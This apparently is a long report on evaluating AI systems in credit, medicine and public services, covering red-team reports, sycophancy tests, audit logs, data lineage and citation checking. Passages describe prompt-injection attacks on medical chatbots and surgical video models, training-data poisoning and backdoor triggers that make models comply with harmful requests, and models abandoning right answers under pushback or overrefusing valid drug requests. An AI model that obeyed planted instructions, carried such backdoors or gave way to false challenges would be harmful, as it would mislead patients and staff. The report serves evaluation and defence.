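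An AUC of 1.0000 is a perfect score, and nobody can predict loan defaults that well. Baviskar attributes the result to features that easily separate borrowers who default from those who repay, but leakage is a likelier explanation, for example from a data field filled in only after a borrower stops paying. The results for stricter cut-offs are also hard to accept. When 17% of borrowers default, a cut-off that flags only the riskiest 10% of loans must miss at least two-fifths of defaults, yet Baviskar reports that it missed 2.9% in calm periods.

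The "stress" was also mild, since share prices were volatile at times in 2014 and 2015 but the US had no recession. Baviskar leaves attacks limited to particular features, such as the facts a borrower can misstate, for future work. The study is too weak to show that credit models become easier to attack in a crisis. Its design is still worth borrowing, because a bank could repeat its own attack tests on data from bad years with little extra work.

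### Injected instructions in medical models

The evidence on medical LLMs is stronger, although it depends heavily on what the attacker can access. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without an attack. In the attacked conversations, software added hidden instructions, some backed by invented studies or guidelines, to one of the patient's messages. An attack counted as successful if the model's main recommendation was unsafe.

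The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94.4%. Without an attack, the models gave unsafe recommendations in 3.7% of conversations. After the simulated patient asked about safety, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

These figures give equal weight to very different harms. Five of the 12 scenarios were attempts to make the model recommend red ginseng, a herbal remedy, sometimes to patients with cancer or bleeding. Another was an attempt to make it recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In the thalidomide scenario, Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times, while the other two models recommended the drug every time.

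Lee and colleagues then tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on three larger models, five times each. It succeeded every time on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and four times on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five successes in five attempts show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 55%, but even that rate would be alarming for this drug. Newer models have since replaced all three.

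The threat model is less convincing than the numbers. It assumes that malicious code in the patient's browser, perhaps in an extension, rewrites messages on their way to the chatbot. Code with that much access could probably rewrite the chatbot's answers too, and then a more resistant model wouldn't help. The model's weakness matters more when an LLM reads documents from outside the hospital and the attacker controls only one of them, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this. They want regulators to require adversarial testing of medical LLMs, though the EU AI Act's robustness duty and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance already partly address deliberate attacks.

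Models that interpret video have a similar weakness. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 100 clips from operations and endoscopies. The tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps and forgotten sponges. Misleading text in the prompt reduced the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 21%.

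Zhang and colleagues also put false labels on the video itself. A label shown throughout the clip reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 50%, and one shown only briefly at the start reduced it to 71%. In a separate test on ten clips with visible bleeding, the words "No bleeding detected" lowered the same model's accuracy from 100% to 77%. Less conspicuous labels, designed to look like part of the equipment's display, reduced Gemini's accuracy less but reduced o4-mini-high's as much as the obvious label did.

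Asking the models to reason step by step was not a reliable defence. Under attack, it raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL on the bleeding clips from 42% to 67%, but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The attacker in this study needs access to the connection between the camera and the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest this could be a criminal seeking a ransom or a hostile state, both of which have far larger budgets than a dishonest patient.

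### Planted data

An attacker can poison a model's training data without access to the hospital. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as unpoisoned models on the standard medical benchmarks. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in the vaccine version of the experiment, 2,000 fake articles increased harmful content by 4.8%.

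Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares an LLM's statements with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five of its alarms was false.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that it takes about the same number of poisoned documents to compromise a large model as a small one, even though the large model learns from much more clean text. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not have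 this effect, but 250 did at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Random testing is very unlikely to detect a backdoor like this, because the test questions will almost never contain the trigger. Gibberish is easy to notice once it appears, but in a further experiment the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For that experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a finished model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

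An attacker can also plant false entries in the reference material that a model searches before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation). *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on several models that interpret medical images. On one set of yes/no questions about chest X-rays, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time without reference material and 90% of the time with clean material. The more effective of two attacks reduced this to between 78% and 80%, depending on the search method, which was still better than having no references. On multiple-choice questions about the same kind of image, the attack eliminated the small benefit of the references.

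### What a red-team report should contain

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use an LLM to summarise claimants' documents for its staff. The vendor supplies a red-team report with an attack success rate of 3%. The agency can't do much with this number alone.

The agency first needs to know which version the team attacked, with which settings and connected tools, and under what threat model. If the team typed instructions into a chat window but never hid any in an uploaded document, it did not test the agency's main risk. The report should list such omissions. It should also describe the effort, including the testers' skills, the hours they worked, the number of attempts per target and what they knew about the defences. A 3% attack success rate is more worrying if the testers spent an afternoon copying known attacks from the internet than if specialists worked for a month.

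The criterion for a successful attack should be precise enough for someone else to apply. "The summary was misleading" is too vague, so a better criterion would be "the summary omitted or contradicted a fact that affects entitlement." The report should also explain who judged the summaries and how often a second judge disagreed. It should record severity in a separate column, because blocking ninety-seven attacks doesn't make up for three that exposed other claimants' medical records, and an average would hide those three.

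Finally, the report should list the fix for each serious failure and the result of a retest. The retest should go beyond the original attack, because a filter may block only that exact wording. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. In one study they cite, researchers tailored attacks to 13 published defences and got past all of them. Retesters should therefore know how the fix works and be free to change their methods. They should also rerun ordinary cases, since defences often reduce accuracy on normal inputs.

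### Can red teaming show that a system is secure?

Red teaming can reveal failures but can't show that none exist. After 1,000 failed attacks, the next may succeed, and the calculation used for random trials can't put an upper limit on the risk from deliberate attack. A vendor can also hire a weak team and present its lack of findings as a good result.

An organisation usually needs to know whether the attackers it expects could succeed with the resources they have, and rarely needs proof that no attack exists. If three specialists with full knowledge of an identity check spend a month trying to defeat it and fail, a fraudster with no inside knowledge and three attempts will probably fail too. This inference holds only if the red team is at least as capable as the attacker in the threat model. It also becomes less reliable over time, as attackers invent new methods and vendors update their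 models.

Formal verification and randomised smoothing can guarantee that no change below a given size will alter a model's answer to a particular input. However, formal verification requires a great deal of computation for large models, and smoothing reduces accuracy and usually gives a guarantee for only some inputs. Neither method's guarantee covers larger changes, such as a mask or a forged payslip.

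Restricting what the system can do is often more practical. If an LLM has no connection to the payment system, no hidden instruction can make it release a payment. Engineers can check that the connection doesn't exist. But an employee who reads a manipulated summary may still approve the payment.

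## Testing how a system responds to correction and pushback

People who mean no harm can also push a system into error. A doctor may dispute an LLM's summary of a patient's history, perhaps because she is thinking of another patient. A loan officer may tell an assistant that it has misread a payslip, and a benefits claimant may object that it has recorded the wrong number of children. Any of them may be right or wrong, and the system should change its answer only if they are right.

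Corrective pressure is any challenge or correction, right or wrong, that a system receives after it has answered. It can expose a system's tendency to abandon a right answer when wrongly challenged, or to keep a wrong answer when validly corrected. The first failure is a form of sycophancy, an LLM's tendency to go along with users even when this makes its answers less accurate.

Honest pushback and deliberate attacks need different tests. Honest users don't search for weaknesses as attackers do, so an evaluator can sample the challenges they typically make and estimate how often the system responds badly. The remedies also differ. A bank can lock an account after three suspicious attempts, but a benefits agency shouldn't lock out a claimant for correcting the record three times.

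Because a conventional credit-scoring model doesn't respond to argument, an evaluator can instead correct a false entry in a refused applicant's record and check whether the lender recalculates the score and reconsiders the refusal.

### Two error rates

Suppose an LLM answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. An evaluator falsely challenges every right answer, and the model abandons 120 (15%). The evaluator also gives a valid correction for each of the 200 wrong answers, and the model fixes 90 (45%). The table compares this model with two extreme ones.

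| | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers repaired | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 120 of 800 (15%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 770 |
| Model that never changes its answer | 0 of 800 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 800 |
| Model that always gives way | 800 of 800 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 200 |

An evaluator who reported only one rate could recommend the model that never changes its answer, which scores perfectly in the first column, or the model that always gives way, which scores perfectly in the second.

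The last column assumes that people challenge every answer. Suppose instead that doctors dispute 5% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The example model then drops 6 of the 40 disputed right answers and corrects 45 of the 100 disputed wrong ones, so it ends with 839 right answers. Whether pushback helps or harms depends on both the model and how often users are right.

Published sycophancy figures often combine changes from wrong to right answers with changes from right to wrong. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models from 2024 on mathematical and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. But the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.66%. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the use of one label for both, since a user would want the model to correct a mistake after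 a valid challenge.

These percentages are also shares of all cases, so they are not the two error rates. If 43.52% of cases went from wrong to right, at most 56.48% can have started with a right answer. Since 14.66% of all cases went from right to wrong, the models dropped at least 26% of their initially right answers.

### A protocol, step by step

A basic test has five steps:

1. The evaluator asks a question and checks the first answer against a reference. A model can't abandon a right answer that it never gave, so *SPINE* (2026), a test of long conversations, records a wrong first answer separately as ignorance.
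2. The evaluator challenges the answer with bare doubt ("Are you sure?"), a claim of authority, a false citation or real evidence.
3. The evaluator repeats or strengthens the challenge over several turns.
4. The evaluator asks for a final answer in a fixed form and calculates both error rates.
5. In a control run, the evaluator replays the same conversation without the challenge and simply asks again.

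The control matters because LLMs sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. If the example model drops 120 right answers after a false challenge but drops 40 when the evaluator repeats the question neutrally, the challenge accounts for only 80 of them, or 10% of the answers the model first got right. This adjustment can be large. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers to long arithmetic problems without any challenge.

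Scoring is harder when the challenge contains some evidence. If a user cites a plausible trial that doesn't exist, a model that can't look it up has some reason to change its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that evaluators should judge a change by the support available to the model at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. That is a fair way to judge the model's reasoning, but a hospital also needs to know how often the final answer is wrong, because a wrong answer does the patient the same harm whether or not the model had good reason to change it.

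Free-text answers also need a judge, usually another LLM. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) mentions the concern that evaluators typically use judges whose verdicts nobody has compared with human opinion.

### How the form of the challenge changes the result

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models. They began with 240 short moral stories, which have no agreed right answer, and measured how much more often a model changed its verdict after pushback than in the control. Some follow-up lines asserted the opposite verdict, while others expressed doubt without proposing a verdict.

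A model's rank under one kind of challenge was almost uncorrelated with its rank under the other (the average correlation was −0.01). A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict in an extra 38% of cases, and mild doubt did so in an extra 5%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13% and 22%. A vendor could therefore make its product look better than a rival's by choosing the wording of the challenge.

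The models also changed their answers far more often on stories where their first answers varied. When at least 4 of a model's 21 first answers differed from the majority, the effect of the opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger than when all 21 agreed. An average over mostly easy cases will therefore understate the problem for borderline loan applications and benefit claims, which people probably dispute more than clear ones.

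Two models often changed their answers to arithmetic problems when challenged, but for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation. It showed working in 15% of its replies in the control and in 70–91% under most of the polite challenges. At least 84% of those reworked replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new working. When given the opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

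*SPINE* measured how often models gave way under repeated pressure, at intervals of five turns, and found that the rate rose with the length of the conversation for every model. The most effective kind of pressure may also change with repetition. In tests of models that interpret images, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that an appeal to authority worked better than social pressure in a single turn, but less well under repeated pressure.

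Kim and Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models are more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raises it in reply than when both arguments are presented together. A bank using an LLM to assess a disputed case might therefore do better to submit both sides together in a new conversation than to continue the old one.

### Why a firmer model may be harder to correct

Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, which was right half the time. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 98% and 27%. A buyer who tested only user suggestions would prefer Opus 5 and miss its resistance to trustworthy sources. These averages combine right and wrong suggestions, so they don't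 show how often each model accepted a wrong suggestion or rejected a right one, but they do suggest that Opus 5 resists users partly because it resists corrections in general.

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training that rewards answers people like, but Shapira and colleagues dispute that this is the whole explanation. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer barely changed how often they followed a user's false claim, which suggests that they give too much weight to any claim in the conversation. If so, making them ignore users may also make them ignore evidence. When the researchers added instructions against sycophancy, the models also adopted fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources.

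Training a model to resist pushback can also make it worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given real evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points.

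The trade-off isn't inevitable. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 better on both measures. Training for both goals at once improved both measures on three of four datasets for Llama 3.1, but on only one of four for Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best to begin with. An organisation that buys a "less sycophantic" model therefore can't infer the second error rate from the first and has to measure it separately.

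Asking several models to check one another also puts pressure on each model to change its answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimous agreement among a model's peers increased harmful changes when the peers were wrong much more than it increased useful changes when they were right.

### Experiments in medicine

In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 LLMs play an emergency doctor and another LLM play a patient who kept asking for unnecessary care: an opioid for simple back pain, an antibiotic for viral sinusitis or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. The doctor's instructions included the relevant guideline, and each of the 1,425 conversations ran for ten exchanges.

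The models gave way in anywhere from 0% to 100% of conversations. Seven gave way in fewer than 10%, and six in more than half. Patients got the scan 44% of the time, the antibiotic 38% and the opioid 27%. The patient's tactic, such as fear or a supposed medical study, made no significant difference. Three LLMs judged the results, and two physicians who reviewed 95 of the conversations agreed with them almost perfectly on whether the model had given way.

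Two models never gave in, but every patient in the study had an invalid objection. A model that refused every scan would also have scored perfectly, even if it would refuse one to a patient who mentioned a new and worrying symptom in the sixth exchange. The study would need a second group of patients with valid objections to catch that failure.

A false premise in a user's first question also tests whether a model will contradict the user, though it isn't corrective pressure in the strict sense. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to explain why a drug was safer than the same drug under another name, for example why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match the names almost perfectly when asked directly, yet GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. The most resistant model, Llama 3 70B, refused 21.

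Telling the models they could refuse and reminding them to recall the facts first raised the refusal rate of GPT-4 and GPT-4o to 94%. Both instructions are easy to add, but the second works only if the developer anticipates what kind of fact the user will get wrong.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted subtler errors. They wrote 300 clinical cases, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin". According to HealthDay, six chatbots accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A typing error or an outdated note could introduce a similar false detail into a real record. Vendors have since replaced the models used in all these medical experiments, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but a hospital can reuse the test designs.

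### Experiments in finance and public services

Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested eight models on questions about company accounts. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. After each answer, a simulated user rejected it and either asked the model to try again or proposed a wrong answer. The table shows the results for two of the models.

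| Share of answers that were correct | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any challenge | 87% | 87% |
| After the user rejected the answer | 91% | 72% |
| After the user proposed a wrong answer | 87% | 45% |

Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly half of its correct answers under pushback, which is a larger effect than the low to modest one Zhao and colleagues describe. Overall accuracy can also hide changes. GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 87%, which could mean that it changed no answers or that it corrected as many wrong answers as it abandoned right ones. The user never proposed the right answer, so the experiment did not measure how models respond to valid corrections.

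Most models lost more accuracy when the question came with invented user preferences and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer than when they faced open disagreement. With this information included, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83% to 24%. Most models mentioned the information's influence in fewer than half of their answers, so an analyst reading the answers would often have no warning. Filtering the information with another LLM recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

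*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on public services by simulating people looking for food, housing and other help in the US state of Indiana. The models had to question each person, search a database of 3,971 services and recommend the right one. Some of the simulated people contradicted themselves once, for example by saying they were available on Thursday morning and then ruling it out, but gave the correct fact if the model asked.

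GPT-5.4 chose the right services in 39 of 48 conversations with clear, cooperative users, but in only 9 of 48 with users who contradicted themselves. Qwen3.7-Max, the best model with clear users, fell from 41 to 20. A single clarifying question would have resolved each contradiction, so the models mostly failed by acting before they had established what the user meant. The users were simulated by LLMs, and the Oxford study of medical chatbots found that simulated patients succeed on different cases than real people do. An agency should therefore repeat the test with real claimants before relying on these results.

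### Corrections that need to last

A model may accept a correction but later fail to use it. An evaluator can test for this by correcting a fact, discussing other matters for several turns and then asking something that depends on the fact. If a claimant corrects the number of children from two to three, a calculation ten turns later should use three. In *HoosierHelp*, when a search found nothing and the models had to try again, some lost details they had already collected.

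Fanous and colleagues reported that sycophantic behaviour persisted in 78.5% of cases as the challenges continued. They label a change of answer sycophantic whether it goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so this figure combines lasting corrections with lasting errors. An evaluator should track the two separately and also falsely challenge an answer after the model has corrected it.

An LLM doesn't normally learn from its conversations, so the next doctor may get the same error a colleague corrected yesterday. The hospital can store the correction where the model will find it, but a stored mistake will also affect every later user. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this problem by having a memory tool supply misleading preferences. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 39% with these preferences and 83% without them.

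The vendor can also retrain the model, but this may cause errors in cases it used to handle correctly. Suppose retraining corrects 60 of the example model's 200 wrong answers but makes 40 of its 800 right answers wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and an evaluator will notice the 40 new errors only by keeping the old cases and comparing the answers one by one. A change plan that a medical regulator has approved in advance could include such a comparison.

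Chen and colleagues retrained two models to refuse illogical drug requests. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate for such requests about cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%, and its scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed. The researchers concluded that the training had not caused excessive refusals, but the retrained GPT-4o mini fulfilled only 15 of 20 valid requests, and the retrained Llama 3 8B only 12. The sample is small, but a hospital would want to know why a model refuses a quarter or more of valid requests.

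Retraining can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering and agreeable (*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, 2025). Official methods for catching such problems after release are still immature. In a March report on monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance.

### Should regulators require such a test?

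No regulator or standards body appears to require a pushback test by name for AI in banking, healthcare or public administration. The nearest official demand came in December 2025, when dozens of US state and territorial attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (Gizmodo, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*). They asked for safety tests before release and for independent audits, Storyboard18 reports. Their letter concerned consumer chatbots and created no new law, but they cited existing duties to warn users of risks and not to market defective products, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025).

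More general duties could cover pushback. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and its human oversight rules are of little use if the system persuades its overseers to drop valid objections. Medical device regulators expect evidence that a product works in its intended use, which for a chatbot includes conversations with patients who disagree with it. European data protection law gives people the right to have false information about them corrected, but correcting a record doesn't guarantee that an LLM will use the new entry. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) proposes six dimensions for evaluating LLMs for Dutch government use, and a pushback test would fit under the one on factual errors.

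Peng and colleagues want certification of clinical AI to include conversations that put the model under pressure. Their best argument is that a model's size, age and medical benchmark scores did not reliably predict whether it would give in, so a regulator can't tell from the evidence vendors already supply. The tests are also cheap compared with a clinical trial.

The main objection is that there is no agreed protocol, and Huang and Zhang's results imply that a different wording could reverse the ranking of two products. A limit on how often a model gives way would also reward vendors for making it resist correction, and they could train it on the published challenges. These are good reasons not to set a pass mark yet, but not to leave the behaviour unmeasured. Regulators could require vendors of conversational systems to report both error rates alongside a neutral control, using challenges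 from the buyer's own work. A benefits agency could draw them from its complaint files, which include both valid and mistaken complaints.

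## Records, data lineage and checking sources

An agency can use complaint files to test its system, but it can settle an individual complaint only if it knows what the system did in that case. Suppose an agency stops a payment in March after an LLM summarised the claimant's documents, and the claimant appeals in September. By then the vendor has replaced the model, the agency has rewritten its instructions to the model, and someone has edited the guidance page the model searched. Unless the agency kept a record at the time, nobody can find out what the caseworker saw.

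People use the word "traceability" for three different abilities:

- **Decision reconstruction** means working out what happened in one case, from the input to the action that a person took.
- **Data lineage** is the documented path of data from its origin to the model that uses it.
- **Citation support** ties a generated statement to a document that backs it up.

An organisation can have records, data lineage or checkable sources without having the other two. A hospital's chatbot may link every sentence to a medical guideline even though the hospital stores no conversations. A bank may be able to recompute every refusal without knowing where the income figures in its training data came from.

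### What to store for each decision

The table lists what the agency needs for the September appeal.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Input | Did the model receive all the claimant's documents, and nobody else's? |
| Model and prompt version | Which model ran, and with what instructions? |
| Settings | How much randomness did the agency allow, and did a length limit cut the summary short? |
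| Retrieved documents | Which version of the guidance did the model use? |
| Tool calls | Did the model look up the claimant's income, and what figure came back? |
| Output | What did the caseworker see? |
| Human action | Did the caseworker accept, edit or overrule the summary? |
| Time | Did the caseworker decide before the missing payslip arrived? |

Organisations easily forget to record what the human reviewer did, because the final outcome seems to cover it. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which vendors use AI to review requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The clinicians therefore approved at least 22 of every 38 requests (58%)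 that the AI had not. Nobody could have calculated this from the final approvals alone. Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how long each review took, because an employee who confirms a ten-page summary in four seconds has probably not read it.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Public algorithm registers, such as the one that lists the Department for Work and Pensions' advances model, describe each tool in general terms and do not record individual decisions.

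### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An auditor can run a stored input through the stored version of a conventional credit model and expect the same score. This may not work with a generative model that runs on a vendor's servers. Many vendors let customers turn off random word choice, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring word, but its answers can still vary.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A vendor's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

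The vendor may also have updated or withdrawn the model, so the agency has to store the original output. If the same version is still available, the agency can rerun it to check whether an error is systematic. Suppose the summary left out the claimant's third child. If 100 reruns all leave the child out, the error is systematic and has probably affected other families. If only two do, the claimant was unlucky and the agency has less reason to reopen other cases.

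### Making changes to a log detectable

A log is weak evidence if the organisation it might embarrass can rewrite it unnoticed. A hash chain makes changes detectable using a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

1. The system writes the first entry and computes its hash.
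2. It attaches that hash to the second entry before computing the second hash, and continues in the same way. In symbols, *hₙ* = *H*(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*), where *H* is the hash function.
3. Every midnight, the agency sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor.
4. To check the log, the auditor recomputes all the hashes from the first entry and compares the results with those received.

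Suppose an employee alters entry 500 of 1,000. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one attached to entry 501. The employee could recompute every hash from 500 to 1,000 to make the log consistent again, but the last hash would then differ from the one the auditor holds. Without the third step, an insider with full access could rewrite the whole chain undetected. Even with it, they could still alter the current day's entries until midnight.

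A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system logged every decision. Auditors can test completeness separately, for example by comparing the number of stopped payments with the number of log entries.

### Data lineage and the banks' experience

Suppose a lender's model starts to refuse applicants who look creditworthy. Engineers trace the income field from the training data back through a monthly extract to the branches, and find that one branch recorded monthly pay where the others recorded annual pay. They can also list every model trained on the faulty extract. Without lineage records, they could correct the field but would not know which models to retrain.

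Large banks have faced a similar demand for more than a decade. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many could not add up their main risks quickly and accurately across the whole bank (Forvis Mazars, *Risk Data Aggregation & Risk Reporting*, 2024). The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from major economies agree on common standards, responded in 2013 with principles known as BCBS 239. These call for accurate, comprehensive and timely risk data, and were initially aimed at banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. In practice, a bank has to be able to trace a total in a board report back to the individual loans.

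Compliance has been poor. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) covered 31 of the world's most important banks, seven years after they were supposed to comply. Only two complied fully with all the principles, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). In its press release, the Basel Committee (2023) called for more work at all the banks "to attain or sustain full compliance". Even the two compliant banks could slip back, for example if a merger brought in another bank's computer systems.

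Supervisors found notable improvements, and a bank that misses one principle may still do well on the rest. BCBS 239 covers risk reports rather than AI models, for which supervisors have separate documentation expectations, but a bank's models often draw on the same loan records as its reports. If most of these banks could not fully meet the principles after years of supervision, a bank that says it can trace all of a model's training data should have to demonstrate it.

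A bank that uses a vendor's LLM can trace the documents it gives the model, but usually not the internet text the model learned from. Lineage also cannot show whether data suit their purpose. Good lineage documentation would have shown a hospital that the labels behind Epic's first sepsis model came from billing records, but staff would still have had to ask whether those records reliably identify who had sepsis.

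### Checking statements against their sources

Suppose an LLM answers a doctor's question in ten statements. Eight carry a citation, and a checker finds that six of the cited documents support their statements. Then 75% of the citations (6 of 8) are correct, and 60% of the statements (6 of 10) are supported. A vendor could raise the first figure to 100% by deleting the two bad citations, but the second would stay at 60%.

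SourceCheckup, an automated test introduced in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), uses slightly different measures. Statement-level support is the share of statements that at least one source in the same response supports, even if the model attached that source to a different statement. Response-level support is the share of responses in which every statement has support. If none of its sources supports the other four statements, the ten-statement answer scores 60% on the first measure and fails the second.

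In the test, software writes medical questions, and each LLM answers them with links to its sources. The software then splits each answer into separate statements and downloads the linked pages. Another LLM judges whether the pages support each statement. This judge agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time.

Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported. GPT-4 with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. The figures for GPT-4o with web search were almost the same in a revised version of the study published in 2025.

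If every statement by GPT-4 had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵). In fact, just over half of all its answers were. Unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them, so a doctor can't assume that every answer carries the average risk.

More elaborate search tools have also cited sources that do not support their statements. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The share of citations that supported the statements they were attached to ranged from about 40% to 80%. Vendors have since released newer models.

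A source's support for a statement doesn't establish whether the statement is true, because the source may be outdated or wrong, and an unsupported statement may still be true. An LLM can also give a fully supported answer by saying very little. A hospital should therefore check separately whether the answer omits anything important and whether the source is good enough, for example a current guideline rather than a clinic's advertisement. It should also keep a copy of the cited passage, because web pages change.

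### The US rule on source attributes

In its HTI-1 rule, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) required vendors to give hospitals information about the predictive tools in their record software. The rule is part of a certification programme that is formally voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, in Healthcare Finance News, reports that the programme covers software used by more than 96% of hospitals.

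Since January 2025, vendors of certified software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. These include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Despite the name, source attributes describe the tool in general, not the sources of a particular answer. Vendors also have to manage the tool's risks.

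In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish both duties. It would also have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule of October 2026 eliminates only 14 criteria, but it completely removes the source attributes and the risk-management duty (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The old duties therefore still formally apply in early December.

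ONC argues for removal largely on the grounds that source attributes go unused. When it proposed the change, it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that the information had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm. It had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis tools, but concluded that such benefits were not appearing. Vendors of certified software also complained that other technology companies could sell similar AI without the same duties. ONC expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. It regards the safety of algorithms as a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

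A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy tools and monitor their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. Those teams can use the attributes to compare a vendor's promises with later results. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

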